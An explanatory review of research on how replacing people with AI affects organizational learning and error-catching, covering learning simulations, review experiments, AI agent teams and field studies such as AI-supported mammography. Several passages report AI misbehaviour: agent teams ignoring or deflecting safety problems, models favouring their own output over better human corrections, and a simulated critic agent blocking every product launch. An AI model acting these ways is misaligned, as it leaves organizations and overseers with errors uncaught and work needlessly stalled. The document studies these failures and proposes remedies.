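If three of the ten caseworkers in a benefits office phone claimants before refusing them, and their refusals are rarely overturned on appeal, the office can find out that phoning works. It can't make that comparison if one model handles every claim the same way. The office may also lose the reasons behind its checks, which matter when conditions change. A caseworker who knows that the office began asking for payslips because of a particular fraud can tell when that check has become pointless. A statistical model may contain only the correlation between missing payslips and rejected claims.

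Balasubramanian and colleagues present these losses as risks and describe conditions that could weaken or strengthen the effect. The argument is strongest for a single model that does everything the same way. But an engineer could make the software phone a random third of claimants, which would give the office a better comparison than it gets from the habits of three caseworkers.

Simulations published in 2021 by Timo Sturm and seven colleagues point the other way. Earlier work, including *Information Technology and Organizational Learning* (Kane and Alavi, 2005), had added technology to this kind of model to help people learn from one another. Sturm's group had the machine learn alongside them. *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023) summarizes what they found.

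A machine-learning system that learns well from the start reduces the need for people to explore. People can then learn at whatever pace they like, and the organization depends less on slow learners.

Human adjustments to the system mostly help, but their effect depends on how good the system is at the start and whether people explore new ideas. If the system starts out weak and people explore, each increase in adjustment brings a larger gain than the one before. If people mainly exploit what they know, each increase brings a smaller gain. If the system starts out strong and people explore, some adjustment helps but too much does harm, plausibly because people trying out unusual ideas will add some bad ones to a system that already works well. Even so, Sturm and colleagues concluded that an organization needs at least a moderate amount of adjustment to reach a high level of knowledge, and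 that firms should never take people completely out of the loop. They also thought the IT department couldn't make the adjustments alone, because the work requires people who understand the problem.

Their third result is that machine learning can help in changing environments, and its advantage grows with the rate of change, because a capable system quickly turns the beliefs of knowledgeable people into shared knowledge. This could spare a firm more drastic measures, such as forcing people out to make room for newcomers. But it requires a large investment in setting up the system, good coordination between people and machines, and people who keep exploring. So the result that machines reduce the need for human exploration doesn't justify dropping that exploration in a changing environment, where an organization most needs to notice that its rules are out of date.

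Sturm's dissertation also covers a real trading firm, whose traders and machine-learning system both chose among algorithms for carrying out trades. Here the roles were reversed, with the traders trying a wider range of algorithms than the machine did. After the firm began showing the traders the machine's advice, the share of their choices that matched it rose from 5.3% to 34%. The machine also learned from the traders' choices and changed its preferred algorithms. Neither side outperformed the other, but the firm's overall results improved by a statistically significant amount.

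The improvement was small. The reported ranks imply that a trade picked at random from the 40 days after the change beat one from the 56 days before it about 52.5% of the time. There was also no comparison group, so different market conditions could explain some of the gain. Still, the case shows that a machine which mostly exploits can be useful to people who keep exploring. But Sturm pointed out that although people and machines gain from sharing different approaches, they become more alike as they share them.

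### Giving everyone the same advice

Whether people keep exploring may depend on the kind of advice they get. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates scientific communities in which each researcher makes N yes-or-no decisions about how to do a project. The value of each decision depends on K of the others. If K is 0, a researcher can settle each decision separately. As K rises, a change that looks like an improvement may lead away from the best overall combination. A payments office also makes decisions that depend on each other. For example, paying small invoices without a check may be sensible only if someone audits a sample afterwards.

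Simulated researchers could copy a more successful neighbour, change one decision within their own expertise, or ask an AI about the decisions that computers handle well. An AI that recommended the same thing to everyone helped only when the decisions it covered were fairly separate from the rest and the researchers relied on it moderately. Otherwise the community settled too early on similar methods and did worse in the long run.

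Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, the AI recommended one of the best solutions at random, which helped only with problems that split easily into parts. In the other, the AI tailored its advice to what each researcher was already doing, which helped with a much wider range of problems. In practice, tailoring requires people to record details of their work that they often leave unstated, so organizations won't automatically get this benefit.

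Uniform advice may do less damage in a large claims office than among these scientists. Fazelpour and colleagues say that problems often become separable because organizations have standardized procedures and divided up the work, and a large claims office has probably done a lot of this already.

Some real-world evidence suggests that AI advice can reduce variety. *Who Benefits from AI? (2024)* studied AI feedback in chess and found that intellectual diversity fell, mostly among players exposed to that feedback. The study couldn't entirely rule out other explanations, and chess players, unlike the simulated organizations, don't have to maintain a shared rulebook.

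### Should the AI lead or follow?

Many firms have AI produce a broad set of options and people choose among them. *When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) uses a simulation to question this order. Each task in the model is a chain of small decisions whose results are either adequate (1) or inadequate (0). The agent that goes first starts with a few random results. After that, the next result is a 1 if the average of the last K results is at least 0.5, and a 0 otherwise. The person gives recent results more weight in this average, while the AI weighs all K equally. The AI also usually has a longer chain of decisions to make. The agent that goes second starts with results inherited from the first.

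An example with K = 5 shows how much the weighting can matter. The person's weights run from 1 for the oldest result to 5 for the newest.

| Inherited results, oldest first | AI's average | What the AI does next | Person's average | What the person does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | all 1s | 0.4 | all 0s |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 | all 0s | 0.6 | all 1s |

In the first row, the AI keeps the benefit of a good start, which the person loses after two bad results. In the second row, results had begun to improve, but the three early failures still outweigh the two recent successes in the AI's average, so the AI produces failures from then on while the person recovers.

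Sen and Jakkaraju ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. Joint results were best when the AI followed a person who had done well, and the average for that arrangement was higher than the best result they found in any setting where the AI went first. When the AI went first, it produced more than 3.5 times as many interim solutions as the person used. If the person went first and did badly, an AI that ignored the record and chose at random did modestly but consistently better than one that built on it, because half of all random choices are adequate in this model, which is better than a long run of zeros.

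The main result follows closely from the averaging rule, as Sen and Jakkaraju say. An agent that weighs its whole record equally will continue a good record or a bad one. They don't claim that actual AI systems work this way, and they accept that the model could equally describe any two agents, one of which is more swayed by recent events. The less swayed agent could be an old office procedure instead of an AI. They are not entirely consistent about how much the AI should inherit. Their main analysis favours a long inheritance, but the best and steadiest results in their sensitivity checks came when the AI inherited only two to four decisions.

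For error correction, the bigger limitation is that the two agents' environment never changes and neither agent can revise a past decision. The model shows how a bad start could persist, but nobody in it has a chance to notice. In a real office, a supervisor could see the repeated failures and restart the AI without the old record.

Sen and Jakkaraju also tested whether the expert or the machine should go first, using data on 33,860 mergers and acquisitions to forecast how share prices would respond to the announcements. They fitted models to the earlier half of the deals and tested them on the later half. In the expert-first version, they chose variables from theory and a statistical program refined the model. In the machine-first version, the program searched all the variables and their pairwise combinations, and a statistical filter replaced human selection. Expert-first forecasts were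 0.17% worse than predicting the past average, machine-first forecasts were 0.19% worse, and forecasts with no informed selection were 0.28% worse. Nine of the ten expert-first models beat the filtered machine-first one, three by a statistically significant margin. This is weak support for putting the expert first, because every method did worse than the past average and no person reviewed the program's output.

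### From the models to real firms

Simulations can show which assumptions are enough to make an organization less able to adapt. In March's model, two are enough: the facts change, and nobody departs from the code. Replacing people with machines leads to the second condition only if the machines add no useful disagreement of their own. Much of the conflict between Balasubramanian's group and Sturm's is over whether machines can add such disagreement. Balasubramanian's group assumes a machine that repeats the most likely answer from past data, while Sturm's assumes one that can find new answers.

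These simulations can't show how large the loss would be in a real firm. A period in March's model doesn't correspond to any real length of time, so turnover of 0.1 could mean a tenth of the staff each month or each year. March said that the numerical levels depended on the chosen settings, although the general patterns didn't depend on the number of facts or members. The model also replaces everyone who leaves, whereas a firm that lays people off after automating may hire nobody. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models Revisiting March's exploration–exploitation study*, argue that publishing a model's program isn't enough, and that other researchers should rebuild the model without looking at the original code to check whether the model matches its published description.

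To apply March's model, a firm would need to know how often its rules go out of date, how often someone departs from them, and how often a successful departure leads to a new rule. Records of overrides before and after automation could give rough figures for the last two. The first is harder to measure because a firm may not learn that a rule is obsolete until someone departs from it.

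## Experiments on catching errors in AI work

In March's model, an organization can correct its shared beliefs only if some member disagrees with them, and the disagreement always comes to light. Real reviewers have to look for errors first, which takes effort. Experimenters can study this by planting errors in a document and counting how many of them reviewers find. In some experiments people check work they believe an AI produced, and in others AI agents check one another. An agent is a model that carries out a series of steps, such as searching files and editing a report, without a person directing each one.

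### When the AI is an "employee"

Some companies give their AI agents names and job titles and list them on the organization chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues tested whether this affects how carefully managers check the AI's work. Emma Wiles is at Boston University, and the other researchers work for the Boston Consulting Group's research institute. The team surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their firm listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow.

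About a week later, the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The HR managers reviewed job descriptions and the finance managers reviewed budgets. A marketing site's account, State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026), gives two examples of the errors. One entry-level job required more than ten years of experience, and one budget projected savings from a contract while its spreadsheet showed costs rising.

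The researchers had managers in the same field review identical documents but varied what they said about the author. They told one group that its members had used an AI tool to write the documents. They told a second group that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organization chart. They told the third group that the author was Alex, a recently hired human.

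In all, 813 managers took part and passed an attention check. Across the whole group, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Nearly a quarter of the "AI tool" group couldn't correctly say afterward who had written the documents, so some managers may have paid little attention to the label.

Managers whose firms already listed AI agents on a chart did respond to the label. The table compares the two AI labels for these managers. The second column is the "AI tool" average plus the estimated effect.

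| Managers in firms that list AI agents | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors found | 37% | 30% |
| Share of flags that were real errors | 70% | 62% |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

Wiles and colleagues combine the first two rows into a single accuracy measure called the F1 score. If recall is the share of planted errors that a manager found and precision is the share of the manager's flags that were real errors, then:

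F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average score fell 16%, from 0.44 to 0.37. Reports that the "employee" label cut error catching by 16% rely on this figure, but it also reflects false alarms. The difficulty of the task mattered more than the label. Even managers who thought a tool had written the documents missed 63% of the errors.

### Passing the work to someone else

When asking for a second reviewer carried no penalty, 98% of the managers in the comparison group did so. The researchers then tied requests to a reward. Managers who asked for another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. With this reward, the "employee" label raised the share of managers who asked from 50% to 72% in firms that listed AI agents.

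In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles described these managers as "kicking it down the road". That may partly explain their requests for help, but many of the requests were reasonable. The average manager had caught well under half the errors, so asking for help was usually worthwhile. In the same firms, the "employee" label also made managers' requests match their performance better. They may have known that they had checked less carefully.

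Extra reviews could make up for the weaker checking. Suppose each second reviewer finds 37% of the remaining errors, whoever did the first review. With the "tool" label, half the work gets a second review and about 51% of the errors survive. With the "employee" label, 72% of the work gets one and, again, about 51% survive. The firm ends up with the same number of errors but pays for 22 more reviews per hundred. If the second reviewers also think of ALEX-3 as an employee and find only 30%, about 55% of the errors survive. (This assumes that managers ask for help regardless of how well they did. Since the worse reviewers were more likely to ask, the extra reviews would probably do somewhat more good than this.)

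Wiles and colleagues suspect that the label changes who seems responsible for an error. A manager using a tool, such as a spreadsheet, expects to check the result before signing it, while an employee's work seems to be the employee's responsibility. One manager they interviewed said, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." But a firm can't discipline the technology or hold it legally liable.

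Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that managers were most careful when they thought a person had written the documents, but across the full sample their accuracy was almost the same whether the documents were labeled as the work of a person or an AI tool. Managers in firms that listed AI agents did not think of themselves as careless. In the survey, 66% of them said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of managers in other firms.

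### How much weight can the subgroup bear?

Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so comparing labels among managers whose firms list AI agents is reasonable. But the firms chose whether to list the agents. Those that did were larger on average and more often in technology or financial services, and their managers used AI more. The experiment therefore can't show that adding an AI to the chart makes managers careless. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, firm size or the technology industry produced the same pattern, and none did. Some other difference between the firms, such as how they train their managers, could still produce it.

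The subgroup is also small. If 23% of the final sample worked in such firms, each label had roughly 60 managers, and slightly fewer for the accuracy results, which cover only 713 of the 813 managers. The researchers balanced the three groups by field, how often managers reviewed work and how often they used AI, but not by whether the firm listed AI agents. With so few people, chance differences between the groups could account for part of the result.

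Researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find one where a treatment seems to work. They can guard against this by registering their planned comparisons before collecting data. The trial's public registration (Bedard 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) dates from three days before the experiment began. It describes the three labels and the main outcomes but doesn't mention organization charts. The full analysis plan isn't public, so nobody outside the team can confirm that the researchers planned this comparison. They probably had the question in mind, since they asked about organization charts in the survey beforehand and mentioned the chart in their description of ALEX-3.

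Public summaries made the result sound more general than it was. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports "18% fewer errors" in a study of more than 1,200 managers, without mentioning the subgroup. Fortune (2026) also described the effect as if it applied to everyone. The 18% probably refers only to errors found, whereas the F1 score also accounts for false alarms. Errors found fell by 7.1 percentage points from a base of 37%, a drop of about 19%, which is close to the reported 18%. State of Brand's account also ties the 18% to firms that list AI agents.

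### Automation bias and the cost of attention

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated this in 1999 with a simulated flight task. People with a mostly reliable automated aid missed more of the events it failed to report than people without the aid did.

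Checking less can also be a reasonable choice, although the word "bias" suggests a lapse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua modelled a reviewer whose effort falls as the AI improves, because each extra minute of checking is less likely to find an error. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a better AI could lead to worse results. Suppose checking a case takes 1.5 minutes and catches half the errors, and each missed error takes the reviewer 20 minutes to deal with later. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2 minutes per case, so the reviewer checks and 10% of cases end up wrong. If the AI is wrong only 12% of the time, checking saves 1.2 minutes per case. That is less than the 1.5 minutes it takes, so the reviewer stops checking and 12% of cases end up wrong.

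In this example, the better AI does harm only if its error rate is between 10% and 15%. Above 15%, the reviewer still checks, and below 10%, the AI leaves fewer errors than the original pair even if nobody checks. Whether the reviewer checks also depends on what they personally lose from an error. If an error takes 20 minutes of the reviewer's time but sets the firm back a day, the reviewer will stop checking long before the firm would want.

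Dell'Acqua ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. Some were randomly assigned to receive AI recommendations, and the quality of the AI also varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on the résumés and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically. Those with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, so firms may not be able to rely on experience as a safeguard.

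This experiment is now largely outdated as a guide to AI quality, since its AI recommended candidates but couldn't discuss them with the recruiter. But the incentive it describes doesn't depend on the kind of AI. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. Some workers benefit, while others rationally delegate too much and check too little. The paper also cites evidence that people check less when work is complex or time is short, which is often when failures are most likely.

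### Would the AI do better alone?

Dell'Acqua's result seems to support keeping reviewers attentive, perhaps even by giving them a worse AI. But the economist Jason Collins asked whether even attentive reviewers do better than the algorithm alone. If they don't, an inattentive reviewer may do less damage than an attentive one who overrules good recommendations.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI working together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The experiments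 were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before the current generation of models, so they can't show how often today's AI is better than people alone.

The reason is simple for a yes-or-no decision. Let a be the share of cases that the AI gets right alone. Let c be the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Then:

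accuracy with a reviewer = a + (1 − a)c − af

The reviewer helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than af. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the AI's mistakes would exceed the managers' average detection rate in the subgroup above.

| AI alone is right on | Most good decisions the reviewer can spoil before doing net harm |
|---|---|
| 70% of cases | 17% |
| 90% of cases | 4.4% |
| 98% of cases | 0.8% |

As the AI becomes more accurate, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions to override by mistake. This supports full replacement where the AI is highly accurate and all mistakes are equally serious. It also shows how a firm could draw the wrong lesson from a year with few AI errors. Suppose the reviewer wrongly overrides 3% of correct decisions. While the AI is right 98% of the time, the reviewer lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and anyone studying efficiency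 would recommend removing the job. If conditions change and the AI's accuracy falls to 70%, the same reviewer raises accuracy by about 10 points. By then the firm may no longer employ anyone who can do the review. The benefit also depends on the reviewer staying attentive after a year in which nearly every override was a mistake.

### Agents that leave the problem to one another

Companies increasingly have AI agents review other agents' work. This removes the problem of tired managers, but companies must still decide who checks what. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks, in settings that included a simulated consultancy. The teams were better at achieving business goals but were less aligned, meaning that they kept less closely to the safety and ethical standards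 their developers had trained into them.

In November 2026, Srinivasan and colleagues followed this up with *Aligning AI Teams*, which looked for the cause. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less than agents working alone, and they more often ignored problems or deflected them to others. The study identifies diffusion of responsibility as one apparent mechanism, with each agent doing less because the problem seemed to belong to the group. All the agents were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so a model's good behavior when tested alone didn't guarantee good behavior in a team.

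Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help. Naming one agent as the safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a shared safety specification that set out what the team had to watch for. Srinivasan and colleagues say they have not yet tested these measures on other companies' models.

People show the same failure. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, then staged a seizure by one of the speakers. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut off, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Students in an emergency and AI agents in a software project differ in most other ways, and similar behavior doesn't prove a similar cause. Models may have learned the habit from text written by people, or the division of tasks may produce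 it without any imitation.

These results concern how safely the agents behaved, which is related to error detection but different from it. For example, an agent may notice a security flaw in a colleague's code and move on, so the team fails to correct an error that one of its members detected.

### Sending the work back

Another way to assign responsibility is to put one agent in charge. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested what happens when a manager agent can reject work and order a revision. Their teams wrote business reports about 43 gaming laptops. One agent collected product details and customer reviews, another looked for patterns, a third wrote the report and a fourth criticized it. The researchers ran the team twice for each laptop, with the same models in the same roles. The manager could return work for revision up to two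 times in one run, but could only comment in the other.

A panel of five language models rated reports from teams that could not send work back for revision as slightly more useful, with an average of 4.72 out of 5, against 4.62 for the other teams. These reports also scored higher for clear writing, though that result depended more on which models did the judging. Teams whose managers could order revisions processed about 50% more text, which made each report more expensive.

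The first drafts were equally good in both versions, so the difference must have arisen during revision. Writing agents that had to revise typically kept about 88% of the old draft and added qualifications. The final reports from teams with managerial authority contained 53% more words such as "may" and "could". Agachan and colleagues think the writing agent followed an instruction without reconsidering its analysis.

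Alternatively, a reviewer who makes a writer less certain may help the reader, if the original claims were too strong. Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that their word count can't distinguish honest uncertainty from evasion. When two people compared reports for 20 of the laptops without knowing which team had written them, they chose the report from the team without authority 21 times out of 39, which is close to chance.

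The experiment is better evidence about unnecessary revision than about catching errors, because 85 of the 86 reports repeated all the listed specifications correctly. The managers therefore had almost no checkable factual errors to find. Agachan and colleagues recommend that a team order a revision only when a specific check fails, such as when a claim doesn't match the data. This seems sensible for an office too, because an instruction to correct the delivery date is easier to act on than an instruction to improve the memo. But the researchers haven't yet compared revisions that follow a failed check with revisions that follow a manager's opinion.

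A more speculative simulation suggests that giving a critic too much power could keep a company from launching products. Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, had language models run an imaginary company through nine periods from 1990 to 2040. In one of four runs, a separate critic set numerical conditions that every proposal had to meet before the company could build anything. The board always accepted these conditions, and the company spent fifty simulated years on small pilot projects without launching a product. The judge gave this run the highest scores of the four for the periods with a known history.

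In all four runs, the company was better at recognizing a coming change than at acting on it. In one, a 1996 research memo proposed ranking search results by what people clicked on. The board kept the idea as a research project, built something closer to its existing business, and dropped the research two years later. Better error detection would not have fixed this failure to adapt. But the evidence is weak because the runs had no control group, the models already had information about which technologies had succeeded, and the same model played both the company and its judge in each run.

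### Models that prefer their own work

Models' preference for their own output also matters outside simulations. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. Ghosh also cites earlier research in which language models acting as judges favored text they had generated.

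A reviewer with this preference can undo corrections as well as miss errors. Suppose a model drafts a letter refusing a benefit claim, and a caseworker rewrites it because the draft misstates the appeal deadline. If the same model then chooses which version to send, it may pick its own and restore the error. A firm that uses AI to judge its employees' suggestions could reject improvements on a larger scale because they differ from what the model would have written.

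People also tend to overrate their own work, so offices have a second person proofread reports. Organizations using AI could similarly have a different model do the review, or require the reviewer to check claims against a source instead of choosing between two versions. A different model may still share many of the first one's errors, for the reasons given earlier. It's unclear from Epoch's finding how much either step would help.

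### Replacing people or dividing the work?

Some of these failures would occur in any organization that splits a job between a producer and a checker. Diffusion of responsibility is the clearest case. It appears among people, among AI agents and possibly among managers who review an AI "employee", so replacing people with AI doesn't remove it. A single agent that does the whole job may avoid it, as the comparison with teams suggests, but then the organization loses its second check.

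People put in less effort as the AI improves, partly for reasons that aren't specific to AI. A manager would probably also stop checking a human assistant who was nearly always right. AI makes this more common because a firm can use one reliable model for thousands of cases a day, and because a person who stops checking may lose the ability to check. Studies of skill have examined whether this loss occurs over months and years.

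Wiles's experiment is harder to classify. The human Alex didn't have the same effect as ALEX-3, so handing work to a subordinate isn't enough to weaken checking. If the subgroup result holds up, the problem comes from treating an AI as a colleague who can take the blame. A firm could avoid that and still use the AI by describing it as a tool the manager used.

Self-preference results more directly from replacing people with AI, because when the same model produces and reviews the work, the organization loses a reviewer with no attachment to the original. The empty hedging in the laptop reports, if that is what it was, may also be specific to teams made up entirely of AI. Agachan and colleagues cite another experiment in which an AI manager improved a human team's performance through communication alone. They suspect that the problem arises when the manager ordering the revision and the writer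 making it are both language models.

All of this evidence comes from short tasks. Wiles's managers worked for 20 minutes, knew they were in a study and risked losing only a few tickets. Managers might check more carefully if their careers depended on the budget, but less carefully if they were on their four-hundredth invoice of the day, especially if real errors turned up once a month rather than in every document. The researchers had also thought of the errors in advance, and nobody had to work out that the budget template itself was obsolete or persuade a department to replace it.

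Wiles and colleagues recommend setting minimum standards for review and giving every AI agent a human owner who answers for its work. Their experiment didn't test this advice. The closest evidence comes from the AI teams, where naming a safety lead helped. An AI safety lead has no salary or reputation to lose, so ordinary fear of punishment can't explain why this helped. It probably helped because one agent now had the job of looking for errors. If the same is true of people, a firm may get some of the benefit by making clear who checks what, even before it decides whom to blame.

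Firms could also run this kind of experiment on themselves. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener notices. A payments office could similarly insert a few false invoices each month and measure how many its staff, its software, and the two together let through.

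## Field comparisons of automated and human decisions

Field studies evaluate decisions by later outcomes, such as whether a cancer appeared or a new employee stayed. Unlike an experimenter who plants errors in a budget, nobody in real operations knows in advance where the errors are. Most of these studies cover older and narrower systems than today's AI agents, mainly risk scores and sales forecasts.

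### One radiologist instead of two

The most favorable evidence for automation comes from Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard or AI-supported screening. The women attended four sites between April 2021 and December 2022.

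*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI-supported version worked. Software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious spots on the riskier images, but the radiologists were told to read each case before turning the marks on. They were also told to recall every woman in the top 1% for risk for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. Two radiologists met to decide difficult cases.

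The table's figures for false alarms and interval cancers were calculated by subtracting or multiplying published figures. An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
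| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and screening found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms. In the study of second readers described earlier, there were six or seven extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

Despite the rise from 73.8% to 80.5%, the trial is better evidence that AI support finds cancers sooner than that it leaves fewer to surface between screenings. The percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have had about as many cancers, yet about 420 came to light in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers,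 but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared as interval cancers. The next screening round would probably have found many of them, and a few might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests useful early detection.

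It also wasn't a trial of full replacement. At least one radiologist read every examination, and the AI mainly took over the decision about who needed a second reader. All but two of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of screening experience, so the results may not apply to doctors who learn the work with the software beside them. (Evidence on how AI affects clinicians' skills comes later.)

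*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compares AI with radiologists on 115,973 cases from five screening services. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader found 7.54, but the AI would have recalled 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%, or about ten more per 1,000.

AI and radiologists also miss partly different cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* examined 249,402 Danish screenings from 2014 to 2018, with 2,033 cancers. When set to raise alarms as rarely as the first radiologist, the AI flagged 1,273 of the cancers and the radiologist flagged 1,291. But the AI flagged 117 of the roughly 557 interval cancers, which the usual two-radiologist reading had missed, while the first radiologist had flagged only 39.

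These counts give an estimate of the correlation between human and AI misses. The radiologists' joint reading missed 27% of the cancers, the AI missed 37%, and both missed 22%, compared with the 10% expected if their misses were independent. The formula for checkers with different miss rates gives r of about 0.5, lower than the roughly 0.8 for two radiologists. The true figure may be even lower, because some interval cancers were probably invisible to anyone at screening. If the AI's misses do overlap less with a radiologist's than a second radiologist's would, that helps explain how the Swedish clinics could drop most second readings.

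### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In the Swedish trial, people and software mostly worked toward the same answer. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines what happens when managers reject advice from software. It covers 15 firms hiring for one kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-center work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Human resources managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred.

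The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, which let Hoffman and colleagues compare similar workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Turnover was a serious problem for these firms because they paid for the first weeks of training, and half of the workers whose jobs had ended had stayed no more than 99 days.

Hoffman and colleagues measured overrides by counting, for each person a manager hired, the better-rated applicants who went unhired. They divided the total number of these exceptions by the largest number possible for that applicant pool. For example, if ten applicants rated green (best), five yellow and five red (worst) apply for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow, the yellow hire produces seven exceptions because seven greens went unhired. The maximum would come from hiring four reds,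 each ahead of 15 better-rated applicants, for 4 × 15 = 60 exceptions. The exception rate is therefore 7/60, or about 12%.

The average exception rate was 22%. When a manager's rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) higher, the people they hired stayed about 6% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful that the test didn't measure, their hires should have stayed longer.

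Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so some managers who appeared to ignore the test may have hired a yellow only after every green had declined. To partly address this, they looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and the firm hired later. Passed-over greens stayed in the job about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference too small to be sure of. At the six firms with data on output per hour, exceptions didn't seem to bring in more productive workers either.

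None of the firms let the test decide alone, and the researchers didn't assign managers to follow or overrule it, so the study can't measure what full replacement would do. The managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had fewer chances to learn from a bad choice.

The exceptions showed the firms how yellow and red applicants turned out, a benefit the managers probably didn't intend. A firm could get this information more cheaply by hiring a few lower-rated applicants at random.

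### When merchants knew more than the software

In retail, human overrides of software have sometimes lost money and sometimes made it. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software recommended removing certain products from certain stores, but merchants, who manage the product range, could keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software's recommendation in a random 15% of the stores and the merchant's decision in the rest.

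Merchants' overrides of the software reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. The merchants did worse than the software on mature and declining products but better on products in the growth stage. This makes sense if the software relied on past sales, because a new part has little sales history. A merchant might know that a popular car model is about to reach the age when that part wears out.

In a second experiment, described in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele instead let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast before an algorithm calculated how much to stock. Profitability was 4.92% higher than with automation alone.

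The two experiments differed in the decisions studied as well as in the kind of override, and neither compared the two kinds directly. They therefore don't establish that people should correct what goes into the software and leave its output alone, though that may be right.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Web Appendix* covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The merchants cut the average squared forecast error from 5.98 to 2.35 for growing products, which made up 3% of the range. They adjusted the forecasts for about four in five established products, but the average squared error for established products barely fell, from 2.26 to 2.25.

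Knowing something useful isn't enough to improve a forecast, because every adjustment also adds some noise. Let e be the algorithm's error and m the merchant's change, so the new error is e + m. Then:

variance(e + m) = variance(e) + variance(m) + 2 × covariance(e, m)

Merchants' changes reduce the spread of forecast errors only if their covariance with the algorithm's errors is below minus half the variance of the changes. Above that threshold, the changes add more noise than they remove. At this chain, the variance of the changes was 2,361, which put the threshold at about −1,181. The covariance was −2,065, so the merchants removed more noise than they added. If it had been −1,000, the merchants would still have known something about the algorithm's errors but would have made the forecasts worse.

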